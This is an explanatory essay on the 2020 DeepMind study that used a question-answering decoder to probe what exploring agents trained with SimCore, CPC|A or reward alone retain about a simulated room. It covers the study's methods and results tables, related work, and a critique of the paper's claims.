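# Felix Hill and colleagues on questioning predictive agents: what "Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering" (2020) found and what it means for interpretability

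## What did Hill and his colleagues want to find out?

In 2020 eleven researchers, ten of them at the London AI company DeepMind, published a study of what an artificial agent learns about a room by moving around in it. The agent was a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and it steered a simulated body through a simulated 3D room. Its training rewarded it for exploring, and some versions also had to predict what they would see next. Nobody taught it any words. The researchers then trained a second network to use what the first had retained to answer English questions about the room, such as how many blue objects were in it. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) proposed this method as a general way to find out what an agent's network represents.

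Abhishek Das and Federico Carnevale are equal first authors. Das was a Georgia Tech student who spent a semester interning at DeepMind in London (Georgia Tech, 2019). Felix Hill, a DeepMind research scientist with a doctorate on how neural networks learn from text, is the last and corresponding author. Hill also explained in a public lecture why the question seemed worth asking, and the slides list the work as "Carnevale et al."

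Hill and his colleagues started from the problem that an agent's skill doesn't show how much it knows about its surroundings. Even if an agent has learned to climb ladders and avoid snakes perfectly, we can't tell whether it knows that the ladders are brown, that there are five snakes nearby, or that it is halfway up a three-level tower with one ladder left to climb. Watching it for longer may not help, because a network can learn to turn away from snake-like patches of pixels without counting the snakes.

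### Knowing how and knowing that

Climbing ladders takes procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do something. Knowing that the ladders are brown is propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives knowing how to play the piano or make a pie as examples of the first kind, and knowing that Turin is in Italy as an example of the second.

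Philosophers disagree about how different knowing how is from knowing that. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that they are distinct in kind, and for a long time most philosophers agreed. In the last twenty years or so, some "intellectualists" have revived the opposite view, that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing some truth about a way of doing it. In a common counterexample, a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells you that you could swim that way too. You now know a truth about how to swim, but you might still be unable to do it. Intellectualists usually reply that you have to grasp the truth in a specifically practical way, a notion their critics find obscure.

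The pupil at the poolside knows the fact but lacks the skill. The worry about the snake-avoiding agent is the reverse, that it might avoid snakes without knowing how many there are. This worry remains whether or not Ryle was right about know-how, because even if avoiding snakes did consist in knowing some proposition about how to avoid them, it wouldn't follow that the agent knows their number.

Das and colleagues also mention that some philosophers, but not all, recognise a separate kind of knowledge called perceptual knowledge, which comes through the senses and can't be translated into propositions. This distinction matters more than its one sentence in the paper suggests, because the study tests for knowledge that can be put into statements. A network that learns from images might retain a great deal about how a room looks in a form that no one could turn into statements about chairs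 and colours.

The paper gives two reasons for wanting an agent to have factual knowledge. The first is planning. A task with many stages seems to require knowing what things are where and how many there are, as well as having the skills to carry out each stage. The second is trust. An agent that cannot express what it knows in a form humans can interpret may struggle to earn their trust, and if agents are to justify their behaviour to users, people will need a way to uncover and measure what they know.

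The experiments test neither reason. The agents in the study never use a fact to plan anything, and no user ever deals with them. The second reason also fits the method only loosely, because a separate network reads facts out of the agent for the researchers, and the agent itself is no more able to speak than before. The experiments do serve a more practical aim that Hill and his colleagues also state, which is to compare training methods by the knowledge they leave behind, so that designers can find better ones. The wider ambition has lasted, though. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposed "thought logging" systems that would list an AI system's beliefs and similar attitudes over time.

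### Agents, internal states and probes

In this field, an agent is a neural network that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train one. The environment returns a number, called the reward, when the agent does something its designers want, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that the agent gets more reward over time.

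Training adjusts a network using gradients. For each adjustable number in the network, the gradient measures how much a small change would raise or lower the error the designers want to reduce. Training shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Any source of gradients therefore shapes what the network learns to retain. The 2020 experiments depend on this, because the researchers blocked the gradients that came from the questions and answers.

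An agent in a room sees only what lies in front of it, so it needs some form of memory. A recurrent network provides one by carrying a vector, a list of numbers, from each moment to the next. For the agents in this study the update has the form

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the image at time $t$, $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are the previous action and reward, and $f$ is the trained network. The vector $h_t$ is the agent's internal state. If the agent passed a red chair twenty seconds ago and is now facing a blank wall, any trace of that chair has to be somewhere in $h_t$, because nothing else carries over from the earlier images.

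Nobody can read such a vector by eye, so researchers use a probe, a separate network they train to extract a chosen piece of information from it. Neuroscientists used this idea earlier, for example to decode the direction of a movement from the combined activity of many neurons.

A small experiment by Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, shows how a probe works. Their agent moved at random through a square room laid out as a grid. It could see only a patch five cells wide around itself, and its network learned by predicting future observations. A separate classifier, the probe, then learned to estimate the agent's position and direction from the internal state alone. Early in an episode, with no landmark in view, the estimate spread over many cells, and the agent's movements ruled out only a few of them. At step 32 the top wall came into view, and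 the estimate immediately narrowed to three neighbouring possibilities. It took about another twenty steps to settle on one. The internal state therefore encoded both the agent's position and the uncertainty about it.

Guo and colleagues called this a glass-box evaluation. In the more common black-box approach, researchers judge a network's representations by how well the agent performs with them, which is useful if only performance on one task matters. This approach cannot solve the puzzle of the ladders and the snakes, where performance is perfect from the start.

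### From missing words to unseen rooms

Hill came to the problem from the study of language. In *Deep Learning for Language Understanding*, a lecture in a 2020 series by University College London and DeepMind, Hill wrote on a slide that "Understanding is balancing input with knowledge." Hill compared the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". They look alike, but to understand the second correctly, a reader has to know that fruit flies are insects and that insects may like fruit, neither of which is stated in the sentence.

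The lecture's main example of how a machine could get the knowledge was BERT, a language model from Google. BERT is trained on text with 15 per cent of the words hidden, which it has to predict from the words around them. It also has to judge whether one sentence actually followed another. Nobody needs to label the text, so almost any text will do, and to predict well the model has to learn something about the world as well as grammar. Researchers could then adapt BERT to a particular language task with a small amount of labelled data, and it did much better than models trained from scratch.

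But BERT had only text to learn from. People pick up much of their background knowledge by looking at things and handling them, and by the end of the lecture Hill had revised the principle: "Understanding requires background knowledge.... not always from language." So he and his colleagues asked whether an agent could acquire knowledge that matters for language by predicting what it was about to see, much as a model acquires useful knowledge by predicting missing words. Earlier researchers had decoded an agent's coordinates, but Hill was looking for the kind of thing people put into words, such as that there is a teddy bear in the room or that the pencil is red.

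Hill traced the idea that prediction yields knowledge back to Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. The most important precursor to the 2020 paper is more recent: Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of 27,354 words, made up of 10,000 very short artificial sentences such as "woman smash plate". Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary was coded as a string of 31 bits with a different single bit switched on, so the code for "cat" was no closer to "mouse" than to "smash". The network could therefore learn about kinds of words only from the order in which they appeared.

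After six passes through the stream, Elman froze the network and recorded the activity of its 150 hidden units at every word. He then averaged the activity for each word and grouped the averages by similarity. Verbs fell into one large cluster and nouns into another. Among the nouns, animate things separated from inanimate ones, humans from animals, and food from breakable objects. Elman then replaced every "man" with an invented word, "zog", and found that, with no further training, "zog" took the same place in the grouping that "man" had held.

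In a footnote, Elman reported Tony Plate's caution that the activity at any word depends heavily on the words before it, and that words of one category tend to follow the same words. The averages for similar words might therefore resemble each other even in a network that had learned nothing, so one would have to check the clusters against single occurrences of each word. Anyone who looks for structure in a network faces some version of this problem, because the method used to find the structure may have created part of it.

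Elman also pointed out that, although the network had sorted its words into sensible classes, "the content of the categories is not known to the network", since nothing connected the word "plate" to actual plates. He suggested putting the task in an environment, so that a network would extract structure from both its language input and its surroundings, and meaning would come from the associations between the two.

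Thirty years later, Das and colleagues wrote that their results corroborate Elman's. They followed about half of his suggestion, since their agent learns from an environment but its network receives no language. All the English is in the probe. The evidence also differs, because Elman's word classes appeared without labels, while the 2020 probe learned from correct answers. I think the parallel holds for the general idea that prediction can produce structure that nobody explicitly trained for, but it is fairly loose beyond that.

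### What earlier work had left open

Das had already worked on agents that answer questions. In *Embodied Question Answering* (2018), he, Datta and colleagues placed an agent at a random spot in a simulated house and asked it a question such as "What color is the car?" The car might be out of sight, so the agent had to go to the garage, find the car and answer "orange". It learned first by imitating the shortest routes to the object, then by reinforcement learning. The agent was trained end to end, from the pixels and words it received to the movements and answers it produced.

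A good score on that task shows that an agent can learn to seek out an answer. It reveals little about what an agent retains when no question directs its search, because in that task the question sets the goal and training on answers shapes the whole system. In the 2020 study, the agent explores without a question, and only the probe receives one.

Earlier probes had also kept their training signal out of the agent, but each could extract only one kind of information. Guo and colleagues trained separate networks for the agent's present position and orientation, for its past ones, and for the positions of objects. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, used a one-layer network to read position and orientation, and a convolutional network, a type suited to images, to draw a map of the surroundings seen from above. In a random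 "city" of coloured boxes, each building appeared on the map as the agent came across it and stayed there after it had dropped out of view. The 2020 study took its two predictive objectives from these two papers, and only one of them produced agents from which a probe could read answers well.

A network trained to draw maps can only draw maps, however. To find out whether an agent's internal state also records that there are as many tables as chairs, a researcher would have had to design and train another probe. Das and colleagues built a single probe that takes both the internal state and a question as input. One network then covers colours, shapes, counts and spatial relations, and anyone can understand its answers without interpreting a vector. Researchers can also ask it questions that were absent from its training. The range of questions in the experiments was much narrower than the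 "essentially open-ended" space that Das and colleagues describe. The questions came from nine fixed templates, every answer was a single word, and the new questions were new pairings of colours and shapes that had appeared separately in the probe's training.

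## How did they question an agent without teaching it the answers?

Das and colleagues call their probe a question-answering decoder. How much its correct answers show about the agent depends on how well the researchers separated the decoder's training from the agent's.

### The room and the reward

The room was L-shaped and built in Unity, a game engine. At the start of each episode, a program placed between 2 and 20 objects in it, depending on the type of question. The program randomly chose each object's type from 50 options (including a teddy, a bathtub, a tape dispenser and a helicopter), its colour from 10 and its size from three. It also randomised the objects' positions and orientations.

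Each episode lasted 30 seconds, or 900 steps. At every step the agent received one first-person colour image, 96 pixels by 72, and chose one of 26 actions. These let it walk, look around, grip an object, and spin, push or pull the object it had gripped.

The agent earned a reward of +1 the first time it visited each object. Each time it had visited them all, the rewards became available again, until the episode ended. This was meant to lead the agent past everything in the room without favouring any particular fact about what was there. For example, visiting a pink chair earned as much as visiting a white one. The agent had some reason to remember which objects it had already visited, because going back too early earned nothing, but remembering their locations would have been enough.

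This reward also makes wrong answers easier to interpret. In the earlier work on embodied question answering, an agent might answer wrongly simply because it had never found the object. An agent that collects a high reward in the L-shaped room has been close to every object, so its wrong answers must have another cause.

### What the agent carries with it

A convolutional network reduces each image to 500 numbers. These numbers, together with the previous action and reward, go into the agent's core, an LSTM ("long short-term memory"). This is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much old information it keeps and how much new information it adds at each step. The agent's LSTM has two layers of 256 units. Each layer carries forward two vectors of that size, so the full internal state is 1,024 numbers.

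The agent receives nearly 19 million pixel values over one episode. Its core has to discard almost all of them, and training determines what the core keeps. The reward is one source of gradients, and two of the agents also get gradients from a predictive objective.

Both predictive agents have an extra part called a simulation network, a second LSTM with the same layout as the core. It starts from the agent's internal state at some random time $t$ and runs forward for a random number of steps, up to 16. It receives the actions that the agent actually took during those steps, but no images:

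$$s_t^0 = h_t, \qquad s_t^{k+1} = g(s_t^k,\, a_{t+k})$$

Here $g$ is the simulation network and $s_t^k$ is the simulated state after $k$ steps. Only the actions are added after $h_t$, so any information in $s_t^k$ about this particular room must have come from $h_t$. Gradients from prediction errors flow back through the simulation network into the core and change what the core retains. The simulation doesn't help choose actions, so the researchers could have removed it after training without changing the agent's behaviour.

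### Two ways to train on the future

SimCore, which Gregor and colleagues developed, trains the agent to give a high probability to the frames that it really receives later:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimCore}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k} \log p(x_{t+k} \mid s_t^k)$$

The sums cover a few random starting times and a few random later points for each. The loss is small when the model gave the true frame a high probability, and each halving of that probability adds about 0.69 to the loss. The model needs a whole distribution over frames because the future is often uncertain. If the agent is about to turn towards an unexplored corner, a single best guess would be a blurred average of everything that might be there.

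Computing the probability of an entire image is hard, so SimCore uses an image generator called ConvDRAW, which builds up a picture in eight passes from a set of random hidden variables $z$. Gregor and colleagues train it with a substitute for the loss above:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\,\max_{\lambda}\; \mathrm{KL}\big[q_\phi(z \mid x)\,;\,\pi_\theta(z \mid s)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - g_\theta(z)\rVert^2 - \kappa\big]$$

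The first term measures the gap (the KL divergence) between two distributions over the hidden variables. A network with access to the real future frame produces $q_\phi$, and a network with only the simulated state $s$ produces $\pi_\theta$. The gap shrinks if the simulated state already contains what the real frame will show. The second term compares the generated picture $g_\theta(z)$ with the real frame $x$. Its weight $\lambda$ rises while the error is above a set tolerance $\kappa$, so the picture has to be accurate.

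This arrangement addresses a known weakness of powerful image generators, which can learn to produce plausible rooms while ignoring the state they are given. The gradient with respect to the internal state is then close to zero, so the memory learns almost nothing from the prediction, even if the pictures look good.

CPC|A, the objective that Guo and colleagues introduced, avoids generating pictures. A small classifier receives the simulated state together with the 500-number code of a frame, and estimates the probability $d$ that this frame is the one the agent really received at that moment. In each training example the classifier judges the true frame, with code $z^+_{t+k}$, and a false one, with code $z^-$:

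$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPC|A}} = -\log d(s_t^k, z_{t+k}^{+}) - \log\big(1 - d(s_t^k, z^{-})\big)$$

A classifier that gives both frames 50 per cent has a loss of 1.39. If it gives the true frame 90 per cent and the false frame 10 per cent, the loss drops to 0.21. Classifying frames takes much less computation than modelling pixels. But the classifier needs only enough information to tell the two frames apart, and the amount depends on where the false frame comes from. A false frame from the same room a few seconds earlier is much harder to reject than one from a different room, which may look different overall.

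In their main text, Das and colleagues say they take the false frames from other episodes, but in their appendix they say they take them from random moments anywhere in the same batch. They also report tests of both kinds of sampling in the appendix, so the main comparison doesn't depend on which description is right.

### Why predict beyond the next frame?

In theory, predicting the next frame ought to be enough. The probability of a long future is a product of one-step probabilities, so an internal state that always gave perfect next-frame predictions would contain everything needed to predict the rest. Gregor and colleagues argue that in practice this gives the memory very little to learn. At 30 frames a second, the next image is nearly the same as the current one, slightly shifted. The last few frames and actions almost determine it, and older information barely improves the prediction:

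$$p(x_{t+1} \mid \text{recent frames and actions},\, b) \approx p(x_{t+1} \mid \text{recent frames and actions})$$

where $b$ is the internal state from before those recent frames. If $b$ makes almost no difference to the prediction, it also receives almost no gradient.

If two agents face the same blank wall, but one agent has a pink chair behind it and the other has a white chair, their next frames will be identical. Training on prediction can make their internal states differ only if they have to predict what they will see after they turn round. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about text-based agents, citing later work in which training on several futures separated states with identical immediate outcomes.

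Guo and colleagues had already found the effect with CPC|A. In a hilly outdoor environment, they compared agents trained to predict 1 step ahead with agents trained to predict up to 30. The longer range cut a probe's error on the agent's position and orientation from 3.35 to 1.59. They ran each version only twice, but the improvement appeared in all four of their environments.

More recent work on Atari games is consistent with this. In *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Burchi and Timofte (2025) found that their model's representations of successive moments were so similar that predicting the next one was fairly easy. They extended the predictions to 10 steps, using a version of CPC that also takes the agent's actions into account, and their agent's scores improved. However, game scores are only indirect evidence about what a network retains.

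Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have a related problem with a different cause. They can look up any earlier part of their input directly, so learning to predict the next word doesn't force them to compress the past into one vector. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, therefore trained transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next word. They proved that if a transformer learns to predict both perfectly, each state must contain everything from the past that is relevant to the future. An LSTM agent can't look back at earlier inputs, so it has to compress the past into its state whatever its training objective, but it may not keep the useful parts.

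The range in the 2020 study was still short. Sixteen steps last about half a second, and the agents learned from stretches of experience only 50 steps long, or under two seconds. Training within one stretch can teach the core to keep a chair's colour for a second or two. If the colour survives for twenty seconds, it is because the same learned update keeps preserving it.

### How the decoder gets its answer

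The decoder looks up a 32-number code for each word in the question, passes the codes through a small LSTM and adds up the results to get one vector for the whole question. A second, larger LSTM starts from the agent's internal state and receives the question vector at each of 12 steps, but no new images. A small network turns the second LSTM's final state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the word with the highest score is the answer. Das and colleagues counted only the answer at the last step of the episode.

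The decoder's training loss is the negative log probability it gave the correct answer. Gradients from this loss would normally flow through the decoder into the agent, but a stop-gradient between the two blocks them. The documentation of JAX, a machine learning library, describes a stop-gradient as an identity function, meaning that it returns its input unchanged, but one that blocks the gradient. For example, the derivative of $x^2$ at $x = 3$ is 6. With a stop-gradient around $x$, the value is still 9 but the computed derivative is 0.

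The decoder receives the agent's exact internal state. If it answers "blue" when the chair is pink, training adjusts only the decoder's weights, so the agent learns nothing from the question or its answer.

The agent also could not read the question while exploring. If it could, the question might have steered it even with gradients blocked. The environment supplied the question's text with every image, but only the decoder received it, because the agent's core takes in only the image, the previous action and the previous reward.

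The paper is less clear about when the decoder was trained. Its abstract describes the questioning as coming after the agents' training, but a caption describes the two as simultaneous, and the paper plots accuracy over the course of training. If the decoder and agent were trained together, the decoder had to interpret an internal state whose encoding kept changing. Gregor and colleagues suspected that such changes had made one of their own probes unstable. The changes would make decoding harder, but they wouldn't teach the agent the answers.

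### The questions

A program generated all the questions from nine templates. The last column of the table gives the number of different question-answer pairs each template can produce.

| Type | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | What is the color of the table? | 500 |
| Shape | What shape is the red object? | 500 |
| Count by shape | How many chairs are there? | 200 |
| Count by colour | How many blue objects are there? | 40 |
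| Existence | Is there a cushion? | 100 |
| Compare colours | Are there the same number of red objects as blue objects? | 180 |
| Compare shapes | Are there the same number of tables as chairs? | 4,900 |
| Colour by location | What is the color of the chair near the table? | 24,500 |
| Shape by location | What is the yellow object near the bed? | 25,000 |

"Shape" here means the type of object, so the answer to the second question might be "car". One well-chosen frame can be enough to answer a question about colour or shape, but other questions need information from the whole episode. To answer "no" to the question about the cushion, the system must have covered the entire room, and to count chairs it must avoid counting the same one twice when the agent returns to it. The counting questions were still easier than they sound, because 200 pairs for 50 object types works out at four possible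 answers per type.

For some questions, the program also had to control the layout. "What is the color of the cushion near the bed?" makes sense only if exactly one cushion is near the bed, so the program kept generating new layouts until that was true. Other cushions could be elsewhere.

### One question from beginning to end

Suppose an L-shaped room contains a pink chair beside a table and a white chair at the far end. The question is "What is the color of the chair near the table?" At step 200 the agent comes round the corner and the pink chair appears in its image. The convolutional network encodes the image, and the core updates its internal state. The agent visits the chair and the table and collects two rewards. By step 260 neither object is in view, and only the internal state can still hold information about them.

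During training, a simulation might start at step 260, just before the agent looks back. The simulation network receives the turning actions but not the images. If the internal state has retained information about the pink chair and its rough location, a SimCore agent can give a high probability to the pink pixels that reappear at step 270. If it hasn't, the loss is higher, and the gradient pushes the core towards retaining such information, a training signal that an agent learning only from the reward doesn't receive.

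At step 900 the agent may be facing a wall. The decoder starts from the agent's internal state at that moment, takes in the question over 12 steps and outputs a word. For the answer to be reliable, the internal state must contain which colour goes with which chair, and which chair is near the table, in a form the decoder can use. Recording only that the room contains two chairs, a table, something pink and something white would not be enough.

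### Three comparisons

The decoder might answer "pink" because of the predictive objective or for some other reason, so Das and colleagues trained three more systems to check the other explanations.

The LSTM agent has the same core and exploration reward as the predictive agents, but no predictive objective. It is used to test whether exploring the room with a recurrent memory is enough. Because it is paired with the same kind of decoder, it also controls for the possibility that the decoder is powerful enough to get answers from almost any internal state. If the decoder can get answers from a predictive agent but not from this one, the predictive objective made the difference. The comparison doesn't show how, because gradients from prediction train the image network as well as the memory. A predictive agent might retain colours for longer, or it might encode them better in the first place.

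The question-only baseline receives blank images, so it can use only regularities in the questions and answers. For instance, if most rooms contained no cushion, it could do well by always answering "no" when asked whether there was one.

Das had good reason to take this possibility seriously. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested models that received only the question on the house-exploring benchmark Das had helped to create. One looked up the most similar question in the training data and gave its most common answer. It was right 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.3 per cent for the best exploring agent when starting 50 steps from the target. All but six of the 933 test questions had also appeared in the training data. *Shifting the Baseline* (2018), which the 2020 paper cites as the reason for its own baseline, likewise found that models given only the language answered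 nearly half of that benchmark's questions correctly.

The problem persists with much newer systems. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on a vision-language model. The agent failed to reach its target in any of 200 episodes, yet it answered 45.5 per cent of the questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4 per cent when given the name of the target's room but no images. Without that comparison, readers could easily mistake the agent's score for evidence that it had learned something from what it saw.

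The last comparison, the No SG agent, removes the stop-gradient. Its core learns directly from the correct answers as well as from exploration, so it can specialise in the facts needed to answer the questions. If the No SG agent succeeds on questions where the decoder fails with the ordinary agents, the failure can't be because the images are too small to show what a grinder is or because the core is too small to hold the contents of a room.

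Das and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the No SG agent's accuracy an upper bound. The agent is trained to answer the questions and earn the exploration reward at the same time, so it may do neither as well as it could. A high score shows that an agent with this architecture can answer the question, but a low score could mean either that the question is too hard or that the training fell short.

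## What could be decoded from each agent, and why did only one do well?

The decoder answered 60 per cent of all questions correctly from the SimCore agent's internal state. It reached 32 per cent with the CPC|A agent and 31 per cent with the LSTM agent, hardly more than the 29 per cent of the question-only baseline, which saw blank images. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Das and colleagues reported for each type of question. The column for random guessing shows the chance of picking the right answer, which is 2 per cent with fifty object types, 10 per cent with ten colours, 25 per cent with four possible counts, and 50 per cent with yes or no.

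| Question | Guessing | Question-only | LSTM | CPC\|A | SimCore | No SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| Colour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Existence | 50 | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| Count by shape | 25 | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| Count by colour | 25 | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| Compare colours | 50 | 49 | 53 | 50 | 56 | 51 |
| Compare shapes | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 73 | 76 |
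| Shape by location | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| Colour by location | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| Overall | 25 | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

Most of the reported figures carry a margin of about 3 points either way, so small gaps mean little.

All the agents that could see earned a high reward and visited every object more than once, and the two predictive agents earned the most, so poor exploration doesn't explain the low scores. The No SG agent, which learned from the answers directly, got 96 per cent of the shape questions right, so the images and the memory were good enough for at least those questions. The CPC|A agent is therefore an example of the problem that Hill and his colleagues started from, because it moves around the room skilfully but the decoder can identify hardly any objects from the agent's internal state.

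### Where SimCore's lead comes from

The overall score is an average over the nine types of question, and SimCore leads the question-only baseline by 31 points. About half of that lead comes from the plain colour and shape questions, where the gap is around 70 points. The two location questions account for another 27 per cent of the lead, the two counting questions for 17 per cent, and existence and the two comparisons together for only 7 per cent. SimCore scored 73 per cent on comparing shapes, but the question-only baseline scored 70. One answer is evidently much more common than the other, which a decoder can learn without information from any agent.

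Das and colleagues take the location scores as a sign that the SimCore agent retains spatial relations. The scores are far above the baseline, but a decoder might have earned them without using location at all. Suppose it ignores the last three words of "What is the yellow object near the bed?" and names any yellow object in the room. In a room of 20 objects, 18 others could also be yellow, each with a probability of one in ten. If the decoder picks one of the yellow objects at random, its chance of picking the right one is

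$$\frac{1 - 0.9^{19}}{19 \times 0.1} \approx 0.46$$

If it then recognises objects as well as it does on the plain shape questions (72 per cent), it scores about 33 per cent, slightly more than the 30 per cent it actually got. The same reasoning gives 68 per cent for colour by location, where it actually got 59. This estimate is higher because a room rarely has a second chair when there are fifty types of object. In emptier rooms, ignoring the location lowers the score even less.

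This estimate assumes the program wasn't designed to place a second yellow object or a second chair elsewhere in the room, and the paper describes no such step. Recognition may also be harder in a crowded room. Still, the location scores are weaker evidence for spatial knowledge than they look. Asking the same questions without the location would have been a useful check.

### Counts and yes-or-no questions

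Das and colleagues report that all agents perform better than the question-only baseline. This is true of the overall averages, although two of the agents are only slightly above it. On individual questions, the LSTM agent mostly ties with the baseline, and on existence it scores lower, at 54 per cent against 63. A decoder could match the baseline by ignoring the agent's internal state, so the shortfall probably comes from imperfect training. The LSTM agent's existence score also has the widest margin of error in the table, 6 points.

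Counting is the real exception. The LSTM and CPC|A agents score between 34 and 39 per cent on the two counting questions, compared with 24 for the baseline, although the decoder can't identify individual objects from either agent. The higher scores may come from the previous reward, which every agent receives as an input. If an agent's memory records the points for visiting objects, it carries some information about how many objects the room holds, and a fuller room is likely to contain more chairs and more blue things. This explanation is an inference, and it can be right only if the number of objects varied between episodes with the same type of question, which is unclear from the paper. A rough visual impression of how full the room is could also help.

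SimCore also gets 39 per cent on counting by shape, the same as CPC|A. So although the decoder can usually name an object from SimCore's internal state, there's no sign that this helps it count chairs. But on counting by colour, SimCore reaches 57 per cent, well above the other two agents.

SimCore beats the supposed upper bound, the No SG agent, on existence (72 to 60) and on comparing colours (56 to 51), and it ties on two other questions. Das and colleagues suggest that the No SG agent had to trade off the different questions and the exploration reward against each other. The No SG agent's training clearly fell short on existence, where it did no better than the question-only baseline.

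### Was the decoder too weak?

The LSTM agent's internal state might contain the answers in a form that the decoder couldn't extract. To test this, Das and colleagues varied the decoder's depth. They describe depth in layers in the main text, but the appendix shows that it is the number of steps for which the same LSTM runs, so a deeper decoder computes for longer but has no extra weights. With SimCore, accuracy rose as the number of steps increased from 1 to 12, then fell. With the LSTM agent, it stayed at chance at every depth.

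They report this test for those two agents only, so the poor result for CPC|A comes only from the standard decoder with 12 steps. This is a gap because the choice of probe can change a score a lot. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) probed a model trained to predict camera frames in a room of sliding blocks, trying to locate blocks that had left the camera's view. They located 66 per cent of them with a simple probe that read the model's memory one cell at a time, and 89 per cent with a much larger probe that read the whole memory.

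### New combinations and a second environment

The decoder might also have memorised its training questions, so Das and colleagues withheld certain combinations of colour and object type from its training. For example, the training included blue cars and green tables, but "table" was never the answer to "What shape is the blue object?" With the SimCore agent, the decoder still answered questions about the withheld combinations well above chance, though less accurately than questions about familiar ones. If anything, the training made the withheld questions harder, because a decoder that relied on patterns in the answers would have learned that the blue object is never a table.

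The result suggests that the agent encodes colour and type at least partly separately. If it had encoded each combination as its own arbitrary pattern, training the decoder on blue cars and green tables would not have helped it with blue tables. Das and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial.

This doesn't show that the agent could do the same with an object it had never seen. Das and colleagues write that the withheld combinations are "never observed during training", but their example concerns only the decoder's training set, and they describe no step that removed blue tables from the rooms. The program chose colours and types at random, so the agent had almost certainly seen many blue tables.

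They repeated the comparison in DeepMind Lab, another simulated 3D environment, without changing any settings. Each rectangular room held 6 objects from a pool of 20, in 9 colours, and all the questions were about colour. SimCore again came first, with CPC|A and the LSTM agent well behind and close to each other. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one game engine, but the second test was narrow and again used a small room of coloured objects.

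### Why telling frames apart was not enough

CPC|A failed even though it also predicts the future. Gregor and colleagues had already found a similar difference between training methods in their random city environment. Contrastive training, which teaches a network to tell true future frames from false ones, gave the best estimates of the agent's position at every prediction range they tried, but poor maps. Training on the probability of pixels gave the best maps. They suggested that a contrastively trained network can tell moments apart by accurately tracking the agent's position, and can easily tell environments apart without a map.

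The suggestion fits the L-shaped room well. The walls were the same in every episode, and only the objects changed. An agent that tracks its position and has its upcoming turns as input can predict which walls it will see, and a randomly chosen false frame will usually show a different view. The classifier can reject that frame without any information about whether the chair is pink or white. This works equally well if the false frame comes from another moment in the same episode. The chair's colour would matter only if the false frame showed the same view with a different chair, and random sampling almost never supplies such a frame.

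SimCore has no such shortcut. A chair that fills a twentieth of the image covers about 350 pixels, and if the model predicts white when the chair is pink, the loss rises at every one of those pixels.

Das and colleagues tried several versions of CPC|A. They took false frames from the same episode or from any episode, and varied the number of false frames and prediction steps. They reported that no version raised the accuracy of the answers above chance, although their table shows an exception for counting. A separate network could reconstruct a view from above more accurately from CPC|A's internal state than from the LSTM agent's, so CPC|A had still learned something about the room.

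Contrastive training may do better if the comparison is more demanding. In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) trained a model to match its predictions to each small patch of a future frame, whereas CPC|A matches its predictions to the whole frame. Li compared the model with Dreamer, an agent that learns by reconstructing images, on three tasks that involved controlling a simulated body. The two did about equally well against a plain background. When Li put natural video behind the body, the contrastive model did clearly better on all three tasks. However, Li measured reward, and the CPC|A agent of 2020 also earned plenty of reward.

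Li's result points to a weakness of pixel prediction, which has to account for everything in the image, including details nobody cares about. The L-shaped room had very few such details. Mainly the type, colour, size and position of the objects changed between episodes, and the questions covered nearly all of these, so the room was a favourable setting for SimCore.

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) demonstrates the trade-off with artificial data in which only one part of each observation, the signal, was predictable. Training by reconstruction recovered the signal only if the encoding was nearly as large as the observation. Contrastive training across time recovered it with an error about a hundred times smaller but discarded almost everything else. Combining the two methods preserved both the signal and the rest. This only partly matches the 2020 result, because CPC|A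 lost the colour of a chair behind the agent even though that colour is predictable once the agent has seen it.

### Pixels or learned features?

Since 2020 researchers have developed another alternative to pixel prediction, in which models such as Meta's V-JEPA predict hidden parts of a video in a feature space that they learn during the same training. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested such models on pairs of videos, one of which was physically impossible. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never reappear. A model was correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

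V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks. This looks like the reverse of the 2020 result. But V-JEPA was no better than untrained networks at detecting a change in an object's colour, the property on which SimCore did best. Garrido and colleagues also caution that their results don't rule out pixel prediction leading to an understanding of physics.

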